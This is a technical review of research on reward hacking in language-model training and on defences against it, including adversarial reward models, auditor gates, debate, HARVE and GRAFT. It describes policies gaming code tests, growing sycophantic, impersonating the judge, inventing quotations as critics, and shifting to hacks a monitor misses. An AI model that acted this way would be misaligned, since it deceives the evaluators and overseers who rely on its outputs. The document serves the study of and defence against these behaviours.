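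Three judge models were each trained in three ways on answers from an older, weaker group of models. All nine resulting judges were less accurate on answers from a newer, stronger group, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of that drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, whatever the judge was trained on. Retraining gives clearer evidence that the training data matters, since judges trained on the stronger group's answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the weaker group's. Training on the stronger group's answers had little effect on accuracy on the weaker group's, which changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

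Most of the losses in the before-and-after table are smaller than these shifts, so a developer worried about ordinary accuracy may gain more by collecting answers from current models than by avoiding adversarial training. The two can also overlap, because each Adv-RM pair contains an attack and a preferred answer newly written by the policy's starting model. Bukharin and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new ordinary answers from that of the attacks. Doing so would require training a reward model on the same number of new answers with no attacks among them.

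## Does a policy still hack a judge trained this way?

A policy usually still hacks an adversarially trained judge, but later or less often than it hacks an ordinary one. In nearly every published experiment, the policy trained on the adversarially trained judge was at least as good as the one trained on the original judge. Most of these experiments used policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the one larger test, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) retrained a reward model on known exploits, and a 35-billion-parameter policy found new ones.

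### Delay, reduction and prevention

Papers often report that a method "mitigates" reward hacking, which can mean that it delays, reduces or prevents it. A hardened judge delays hacking if the policy's gold score still peaks and then falls, but only after more training. It reduces hacking if, after the same amount of training, the policy exploits the judge less or reaches a higher gold score. It prevents hacking if no amount of training makes the gold score fall. A finite experiment can't establish prevention, because a run without hacking may have ended before hacking began.

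Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with the curve $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the policy's distance from the starting model. We can use this curve to distinguish less hacking from delayed hacking. Suppose $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1. The gold score peaks at a distance of 7.4, with a gain of 7.4, and returns to its starting value at a distance of 20. If adversarial training of the judge lowers $b$ to 0.9, the peak moves to a distance of 10.3 and the gain rises to 9.3, which is a reduction in hacking. If adversarial training only makes the policy move half as fast, hacking is delayed, because the policy takes twice as long to reach the same peak gain of 7.4.

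| How researchers hardened the judge | Policy | Gold evaluator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM | Llama, 8B | Reward model; two language models | Longer stable training, slightly higher peak |
| Combined edits | Llama, 3B and 8B | Gemini 3 Flash | Slightly better answers, less drift |
| REFORM | Mistral, 7B | Gemini | Equal or slightly less harmful answers |
| Auditor's gate | Llama and Qwen, 7–8B | GPT-4, GPT-4o and task measures | Less hacking, but not none |
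| New phrases | Qwen, 0.5B | Matching against an answer key | No large collapse in 20 runs |
| Updates at every step | Qwen, 1.5B; Llama, 1B | Answer key | No collapse |
| Exploits from an earlier policy | Qwen, 35B | Benchmark scored by a language model | Hacking by mostly new methods |

### Longer training before the decline

Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM in two settings, with policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the synthetic setting, which used the same gold evaluator as their simulated attacks, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked after about 50 steps. Across three random seeds, policies trained on the Adv-RM reward model reached a higher gold score, though the gain in peak quality was small. They showed little sign of hacking, and their answers didn't grow much longer.

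In the other setting, the reward models learned from real preference data. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and a public 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The ordinary policy peaked after about 80 steps. The Adv-RM policy stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary policy did.

Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with two ways of combining several reward models and with RRM, a method that adds training pairs using answers to unrelated prompts. Adv-RM was the most stable, but RRM was competitive even though it uses no attacker. Developers can use the two together.

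The longer stable period and only slightly higher peak suggest that adversarial training delays hacking more than it reduces it. However, the two findings come from different settings, and the stable period is measured in steps rather than distance from the starting model. The evaluation may also have missed some hacking by the policies, since Llama 405B had detected far fewer of Adv-RM's attacks on Nemotron 70B than people did.

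Removing common exploits might only delay hacking. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1. An exploit that starts in one answer out of 100 then reaches half of all answers after about 48 steps, and one that starts in one answer out of 10,000 does so after about 97. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer therefore only doubles the time it takes to spread, provided the policy produces it at all.

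Delaying hacking is still useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. A developer with a reliable gold evaluator could stop the ordinary run near its peak and get almost as good a policy with a third of the computation that two rounds of Adv-RM require. Without that evaluator, the developer may let the ordinary run continue well past its peak, and Adv-RM's extra computation allows more room for error in deciding when to stop.

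### Less hacking or slower optimisation?

Tamber and colleagues trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models hardened with their combined method. Gemini 3 Flash then compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, it chose the policy trained on the strongly hardened reward model 46.5% of the time and the one trained on the ordinary model 42.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. With a weight of 0.02, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest.

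The policies trained on hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. Tamber and colleagues treat this as consistent with reduced hacking, but a judge that gave less credit to all unusual answers, good and bad, would also reduce drift, simply by slowing the policy's optimisation.

The results at the two penalty weights help to separate these explanations. Doubling the weight should hold a policy closer to its starting point, much as slower optimisation would. For policies trained on the ordinary reward model, it made the result worse:

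| Reward model | Penalty weight | Wins against the starting model | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Strongly hardened | 0.01 | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Strongly hardened | 0.02 | 55.1% | 37.1% |

The hardened reward model's policies were better than the ordinary ones at both weights. If hardening had only slowed optimisation, they should have been worse, so the hardened model probably guided the policy more accurately. But the same comparison suggests that the ordinary policy had not yet passed its peak, because restraining an over-optimised policy should improve it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hardening produced a better reward model, but weaker evidence about what happens once serious hacking begins. Tracking the gold score throughout a longer run would test that directly.

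Some of the improvement may also come from the medium-strength reward model's slightly better ordinary accuracy. But the high-strength model was barely more accurate than the ordinary one, and its policies did about as well as the medium-strength model's. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness itself helped.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested their REFORM reward models under less optimization pressure. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 answers, the chance of finding it among 16 is about 0.16%. In another test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy by reinforcement learning but stopped early, possibly before any hacking appeared. They also trained a policy on pairs of the starting model's answers, ranked by the reward model.

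In all three tests, Gemini gave the answers harmfulness ratings equal to or slightly lower than those for answers obtained with the original reward model. The answers remained readable, and effects on diversity were mixed. Developers can therefore use the retrained model without an obvious loss of quality, but these results don't show how long it would resist hacking by a policy. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it is universally robust.

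### How much hacking remains

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* includes the most direct comparison between defences. Beigi and colleagues trained policies with an ordinary reward model, with Adv-RM, with a reward model retrained on their own Hacker's answers, and with the Auditor's gate. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Code gaming | Held-out code tests passed | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length in tokens |
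| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 |
| Auditor's gate | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

All three defences reduced hacking without eliminating it. The gate worked best, but even with it the policy gamed code tests nearly five times as often as before training. With the gate, the policy's sycophancy was within 2.3 points of the starting model's, and the policy kept almost all the helpfulness gained in ordinary training. The defences ranked in the same order on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

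The Adv-RM row is also the closest thing to an independent replication of Bukharin and colleagues' result. It supports their claim that the method helps, but the code gaming rate of 36.4% is much higher than the minimal hacking they saw in their synthetic setting. The tasks differ, and researchers may not tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

The code-gaming figures rely on GPT-4's classifications, so they could exclude tricks it didn't detect. Held-out tests are harder to game, and on those the gate beat Adv-RM by only 1.1 points. The paper also says that ordinary training reduced true performance on code below the starting model's, but the held-out pass rate rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. "True performance" may refer to a different measure there.

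The gate also worked better when the Auditor had been trained on the same kind of hacking. In a separate set of runs, the code gaming rate was 61.3% after ordinary training, 19.6% with an Auditor trained on code, and 48.2% with one trained on sycophancy. Sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 38.4% with an Auditor trained on sycophancy, but only to 54.8% with one trained on code.

### Why did the gate beat retraining?

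Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor while the policy trains. Like a retrained reward model, it evaluates every answer but doesn't learn from the policy's new tricks. Continuous auditing therefore doesn't explain the 13.9-point difference in code gaming, although the paper argues that the Auditor acts continuously, while a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around.

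A likelier explanation is that the Auditor trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to evade it. The retrained reward model learned from the Hacker's answers, but those answers were attacks on the original reward model, so the Hacker never searched for the retrained model's own mistakes. A fairer comparison would be to attack and retrain the reward model over several rounds before training a policy on it.

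The choice of bad examples probably matters too. Beigi and colleagues repeated the policy training with Auditors that had learned from different examples:

| Bad examples used to train the Auditor | Code gaming with the gate |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 39.6% |
| All Hacker answers, unfiltered | 27.9% |
| Excess reward only | 21.7% |
| Verified by a task-specific measure | 19.8% |
| Full formula | 18.4% |

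With random examples, the gate did worse than either retrained reward model, so a gate is not enough unless the Auditor has good examples. Filtering the Hacker's answers accounted for 9.5 points of improvement. If the retrained reward model learned from unfiltered answers, the fair comparison is its 32.3% against the gate's 27.9%, a difference of only 4.4 points.

The gate can also penalize exploits more severely than the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss has little effect once a reward model scores an exploit a few points below the preferred answer, and the policy may still get some reward from the exploit. The gate cut the reward for code exploits to about 7% of its original value. Beigi and colleagues chose the gate's severity separately for each task after seeing how different settings affected hacking and quality, which may have given it an advantage over less carefully tuned baselines.

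The gate leaves the original reward model unchanged, so it may also preserve skills that retraining damages. The helpfulness scores are consistent with this, at 78.6 for the gate and 70.4 for the reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers.

A stronger effective KL penalty is a less convincing explanation for the drop in code gaming. Genuine code answers kept about 80% of their reward, so the KL penalty was about 1.25 times as strong relative to the reward. But a KL penalty alone reduced code gaming only to 43.7%, and the policy passed fewer held-out tests.

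### Exploits that policies find unaided

All these methods rely on the attacker finding the same kinds of mistakes a policy would. Li and colleagues tested this by training policies that were never shown the phrases found in the search. Each run trained a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 500 steps, in which it wrote 8,000 answers. The judge was Qwen3-30B, either the original model or a version retrained on the phrases. Each condition had ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K.

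| | MATH, original judge | MATH, retrained judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, retrained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean false acceptances per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false acceptances per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with at least 200 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

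The policies found exploits on their own. Across both datasets, the original judge accepted 13,190 wrong answers, 88% of which were empty. A few hundred others imitated a chatbot's instructions or the start of its turn, much like some of the phrases the search had found. Retraining the judge cut accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74, although Li and colleagues say the empty answer was not among the phrases they trained on.

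The medians show the typical effect better than the means, because one GSM8K run with the original judge produced 5,629 of the false acceptances. Retraining reduced the median number of false acceptances by 76–80%. The answer check is also rough, because it looks for the reference answer anywhere in the text. A solution ending in 15 could therefore count as correct when the answer is 5.

Li and colleagues write that retraining the judge "prevents" every collapse they saw with the original judge, where a collapse means at least 200 false acceptances. None of the 20 runs with the retrained judge collapsed, but that result is still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to about 14%. Retraining largely stopped the judge from rewarding empty answers, but the policy didn't always keep writing full solutions. In two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge, its answers shrank to an average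 of fewer than 30 words.

A larger policy doesn't necessarily hack more. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false acceptances, all below the threshold for a collapse. The policy could solve more problems correctly, so hacking could add less to its reward. They did not train the larger policy on the retrained judge, so it is unknown whether retraining the judge helps at that size.

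Two other verifiers show that a fixed list of attacks can be a poor predictor of hacking. General-Verifier rejected nearly all the attack phrases on the mathematics benchmarks, but the policy hacked it in all five runs. It wrongly accepted about half of the 8,000 answers in each run. When a solution stopped before giving an answer, General-Verifier often supplied one in its explanation and then accepted the solution.

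Omni-Judge was the verifier most easily fooled by the phrases, but the small policy never discovered them and didn't hack even the original judge. There was therefore no hacking to prevent in the version that Li and colleagues had hardened with a balanced mix of phrases. A more capable policy might have found the phrases.

### New exploits after retraining

Baldo and colleagues tested retraining on the largest policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The policy acted as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The gold evaluator was MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations scored by a language model. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 answers per step.

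With the original reward model, the policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored highly, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay" and asking several questions at once. A second language model's scores for the same conversations also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54.

They then used a list of 20 such habits to build new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter, and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%.

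A new policy still hacked the retrained reward model. The MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward increased, but most of the policy's habits were different. Retraining had apparently fixed many of the reward model's known mistakes, but hacking was still possible.

This is strong evidence that fixing known exploits isn't enough to prevent new ones, but it doesn't test the best available adversarial training. A rejected reply only had to show a listed habit, so the reward model may already have ranked many pairs correctly and learned little from them. Adv-RM, by contrast, uses only attacks that currently outscore the preferred reply. The preferred replies could also contain unlisted exploits, since the original reward model's scores helped select them. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, on a single task.

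Even a better attacker would miss some of the judge's mistakes, because it can search only some of the possible answers. Suppose one kind of exploit occurs once in 50,000 answers. A search of 8,000 answers, as in Li and colleagues' runs, has about a 15% chance of finding it. Baldo and colleagues' policy wrote 102,400 answers per run, so it would have an 87% chance. The real chance changes during training, because reinforcement learning can make related answers more common.

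A policy also has an incentive to move to the next-best exploit when retraining removes the best one. Suppose honest improvement can raise a policy's score by 2 points, while three separate exploits can raise it by 5, 4 and 3. If an attacker finds the 5-point exploit and retraining removes it, the policy can still gain more from either of the others than from honest improvement. Retraining prevents hacking in this example only after it removes all three exploits, and only if it introduces no new one worth more than 2 points.

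A judge can still be vulnerable after an attack stops working. When Li and colleagues repeated their search using the retrained Qwen3-30B's own predictions, none of the 807 candidate phrases fooled it. But when they repeated the search using two other models' predictions, some of the new phrases did. A policy could likewise find weaknesses that the attacker missed if it starts from a different model, trains for longer, or can write deceptions that the attacker couldn't.

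### Retraining throughout policy training

Updating the judge while the policy trains could catch exploits as they appear. In Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy collapsed at around step 120 with a frozen reward model but kept improving with one updated during training.

Ten passes through 10,000 questions in batches of 512 is about 195 steps, so the updated judge lasted roughly 75 steps after the frozen one had failed. This experiment comes closest of these to showing prevention, because hacking clearly began with the frozen judge and didn't appear with the updated one. The gold evaluator was also an answer key rather than another model.

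Hong and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from the reward model's finer-grained scores. When they converted its scores to 1 or 0, the policy's average accuracy fell only from 58.02% to 57.86%, so the improvement probably came from the updates.

The updates took their labels from the answer key, so this result is hard to extend to open-ended tasks. There is no answer key for counselling, for example, so someone would have to identify each new exploit and label examples of it while training continued.

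## Can reward hacking be reduced without retraining the judge?

Three methods aim to reduce reward hacking without retraining the judge. Debate training adds a critic that argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. HARVE edits the last layer of a reward model. GRAFT lets the policy learn some hacks but stores them in weights that developers later delete. Debate has the strongest evidence for LLM judges, because it is the only one of the three that researchers have tested by training a policy against an LLM judge and checking the policy's answers against an answer key.

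The usual baselines, KL penalties and ensembles of reward models, also avoid retraining. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which policies still exploited features that every member of an ensemble overrated. The paper's method gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer. It beat an ensemble in most of the paper's tests.

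### Debate with a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

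The policy writes a solution as the solver, then reads it and writes a critique as the critic. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is $r$, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

Suppose that without a critic, the judge would give seven of its eight votes to the answer that treats train times as decimals. The critic points out that 9:40 is not 9.40 hours, and the solver's votes drop to two. The solver gets a reward of 0.25 and the critic gets 0.75. If the solver correctly answers "95 minutes", the critic has no real mistake to point out, and the solver might keep seven votes and get 0.875. Solving the problem correctly then earns a higher reward than deceiving the judge, without anyone labeling either answer. Prover-verifier games also have one model play opposing roles, but they need an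 answer key and they update the verifier.

In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. The critic exists to improve the training signal, so they don't mind if it argues unfairly as long as the solver gets better.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
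| Answer key | 77.3% |

Using a judge instead of an answer key lowered accuracy from 77.30% to 72.63%. Debate raised it to 74.74%, recovering about 45% of the loss, though the gain was only 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

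The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. As training went on, accuracy fell with the judge alone but levelled off with debate, so a developer without an answer key would lose less accuracy by stopping late.

The judge's verdicts also held up better. Kenton and colleagues measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

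$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 66 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.65. If the policy then learns to be persuasive, and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20. The share of answers accepted rises from 76% to 96%, so the policy seems to have improved when measured by reward. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

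Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate the judge or an opponent.

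Kenton and colleagues also tried two changes without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy then fell more quickly after the peak.

### The learning rate as another explanation

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic. Together, these changes may have made the solver learn up to eight times more slowly per step. At an eighth of the speed, the solver would need 2.4 times the length of the whole run to reach the level of impersonation it otherwise reached 30% of the way through. Slower learning could therefore delay much of the hacking past the end of the experiment.

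The main comparison doesn't control for the lower learning rate, because the three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds. Some results are still hard to explain by slower learning alone. Accuracy under debate rose for about 40% of the run and then stayed level, whereas a slower judge-only run would probably have started to decline after its peak. In preliminary experiments, debates with a critic that was not learning did no better than the judge alone. That would be good evidence that training the critic helps if those runs also used the lower rate.

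The 2.1-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain, because a lower learning rate alone can improve a model's best result. A judge-only run at the lower rate would test whether it did so here.

### Critics that hack the judge

The critic is also rewarded for the judge's mistakes. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

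Kenton and colleagues stopped the critic from reward hacking by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. They think the critic will probably learn to hack by default in debate training without such a restriction. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But a critic gets a reward close to zero when it persuades the judge to accept a solution, so by the end it rarely confirmed one. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems and used bold text and capitals.

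Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to mislead, and the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped, and training with the weakened judge then produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic.

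In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate also raised the solver's accuracy, but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in their paper, point out that it used an easier dataset. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could mark most answers correctly. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The two sets of results differ less than their main findings suggest, since the DeepMind critics also hacked the judge until their words were limited.

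Part of the difficulty is persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with an answer key against a frozen solver. The critic learned to classify solutions itself when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

### Editing a reward model's last layer

Debate needs a judge that can follow an argument, so it can't use a reward model that only outputs a number. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for such reward models. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of an answer's activations, $w\cdot h$. HARVE changes only the weights $w$.

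It starts from pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a hacked answer to a good one. For each kind of hack $k$, it averages the differences in activations over these pairs and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v_k$. It then subtracts the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

$$v_k = \frac{\sum_i (h_i^{\text{hacked}} - h_i^{\text{good}})}{\big\|\sum_i (h_i^{\text{hacked}} - h_i^{\text{good}})\big\|}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

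Here $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose there are two activations, each with a weight of 1. The correct train answer has activations (2, 0) and scores 2, and the decimal answer has (1, 2) and scores 3. Subtracting the correct answer's activations from the decimal answer's gives (−1, 2), and the part of $w$ along this direction is (−0.2, 0.4). With $\alpha$ at 1, the new weights are (1.2, 0.6) and both answers score 2.4. With $\alpha$ at 1.25, the weights are (1.25, 0.5), so the correct answer scores 2.5 and the decimal answer scores 2.25.

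The same thing happens in general, because the edit multiplies the score's slope along each direction by $1-\alpha$. A strength of 1 only makes the average hacked answer in these pairs tie with the good one. Reversing the order requires a strength above 1, and the strengths chosen for the paper's eight reward models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

To test the method, Liu, Bo and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hack. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a particular flaw while preserving its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. The unedited reward models scored the good answer higher in 68–84% of test pairs, but some did much worse on particular flaws. One model scored the good answer higher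 only 21% of the time when the hacked answer dropped words such as "likely" and "generally".

HARVE targeted the three or four kinds of hack on which each model did worst. It needed very little data, using an average of nine pairs to find each direction, from the 157 available. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the eight models. RM-Bench is a separate test of reward models, and its figures here are for the hard questions.

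| Reward model | Targeted hacks | Other hacks | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on hacked and ordinary pairs | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

These figures imply a gain of 24 points on targeted hacks, although the paper's text gives 21.1. The text also reports improvement on the other hacks for all eight models, but the listed scores fell by up to 1.9 points for three of them. The RM-Bench gain is not fully independent evidence because the researchers used that benchmark to help choose the strength of the edit. Some RM-Bench scores also fell despite the overall gain. One model's score rose from 32% to 64% on chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

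The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't show that editing beats adversarial training. The fine-tuning used the same 157 hacked pairs, mixed with 785 ordinary ones, and ran for fewer than 200 updates at a low learning rate. It also left the last layer, which HARVE edits, frozen. By contrast, REFORM and Master-RM each added thousands of examples.

Nobody trained a policy on the edited reward models. A policy could learn to exploit errors outside the few directions that HARVE removes. The edit might also create a new error, since an edit strength above 1 makes the reward model favor the opposite of each hack. For example, after an edit to stop the model from rewarding missing caveats, a policy might get a higher reward by adding caveats to everything. A benchmark of fixed pairs would not reveal this.

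### Why penalties favour undetected hacks

Another approach is to flag hacked answers with a monitor and reduce their reward. The monitor will miss some kinds of hack, and the penalty makes those kinds more rewarding by comparison. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem and proposes GRAFT as an alternative.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a problem. Four are hacks that the monitor flags, one is a hack that it misses, and three are honest attempts that fail. Without a monitor, each hack earns 1 and each failure earns 0. If the penalty cancels the reward for flagged hacks, the remaining hack becomes the only answer that earns anything. The advantages, calculated as in GRPO, are:

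| Method | Flagged hack | Missed hack | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Penalty | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRAFT | +1.55 | +1.55 | −0.52 |

The penalty more than triples the advantage of the missed hack. Under GRAFT, the two kinds of hack have the same advantage, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor. (Both are higher than with no monitor because GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the group's average.)

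GRAFT controls where the policy stores what it learns. It adds two sets of neurons to the policy, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, and both are active while the policy writes answers. An unflagged answer updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient to keep the overall strength of training about the same. After training, developers delete the forget adapter. They also train the retain adapter alone on some separate tasks so that it can work without the forget adapter.

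A hack that the monitor misses still updates the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious that GRAFT should work against such hacks. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons it might. A policy that already earns full reward from flagged hacks gains little by finding others. The forget adapter may also make all hacks more likely, so that a missed one changes the retain adapter less. Or the forget adapter may absorb most of the update. Their main experiment provides evidence for the first reason, but they have little for the other two.

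### What GRAFT achieved on small models

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on a number game. The policy must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It returns a solution and a test, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, which the monitor always detects. It can also delete the rule about using each number once or swap in an easier problem, and the monitor detects neither.

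| Training | Hacked answers |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | About 26% |
| Both adapters, without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the policy stopped writing tests that always pass and learned to delete the rule instead, a hack found in only 1.6% of the starting model's answers. The monitor would have reported no hacking. With GRAFT, up to 38% of the policy's answers were flagged as hacks during training, but deleting the forget adapter removed almost all hacking. On a version of the game that can't be hacked, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 79.2%.

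Ward and colleagues saw the same selection in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one task, the reward function gave extra credit for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor detected all of them except "indeed". The penalised policy learned to use "indeed" consistently, much as the policy in Jiang and colleagues' study learned to evade a word-based detector.

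A supervised version of GRAFT was also tested on a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of its training examples contained reward hacking, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When explicitly prompted to subvert 99 coding tasks, the trained model hacked none of them, while a model trained only on honest examples hacked about 30%. Each method had a single training run, and without that prompt most methods had similarly low hacking rates.

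Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, that their experiments are limited to small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, they used programmed rules as monitors and deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail. The results therefore show how a penalty can backfire, but not how often it does with an LLM judge.

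GRAFT can also fail. If the policy comes to write only hacks, it has no honest answers to learn from. This happened in one variant of a sorting task, where an ordinary penalty did slightly better. Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills that ended up in it. Simpler methods may work as well when prompts differ in few other ways that hacks can exploit. For example, when only half the prompts in the number game could be hacked, training with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removing that prompt, worked as well as GRAFT.

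### What each method needs, and combining them

| | Debate | HARVE | GRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | None during training | Pairs of good and hacked answers | A monitor that catches some hacks |
| Access | The judge's verdicts | The reward model's activations and last layer | The policy's weights |
| Extra computation | More training steps, plus critiques to write and judge | Very little | Two adapters and some separate training |
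| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Yes, against an LLM judge | No | Yes, against programmed rewards |

Debate suits a developer who has no labels and can train for longer. HARVE needs so few resources that a developer could try it on any reward model whose weights are available, but they would still need to check how a policy trained with the modified reward model behaves. How well GRAFT works depends on the monitor. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs no labelled hacks, but it suppressed only about 63% of hacking, less than versions with labels did.

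None of these experiments used an adversarially trained judge, though all three methods could. For debate, the judge would be best trained on the critic's own dishonest critiques. If it learned to ignore invented quotations and capital letters, the critic might be allowed to write longer critiques, with room to explain subtle errors. In mathematics, an answer key could be used to identify misleading critiques. Without an answer key, labelling them would again be a problem.

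HARVE's formula requires pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, and an attacker such as Adv-RM could supply them. Adv-RM's attacks resemble one another, which is a drawback in retraining but might help HARVE define a few clear directions. Developers could then compare an edited reward model with one retrained on the same attacks, by training a policy on each.

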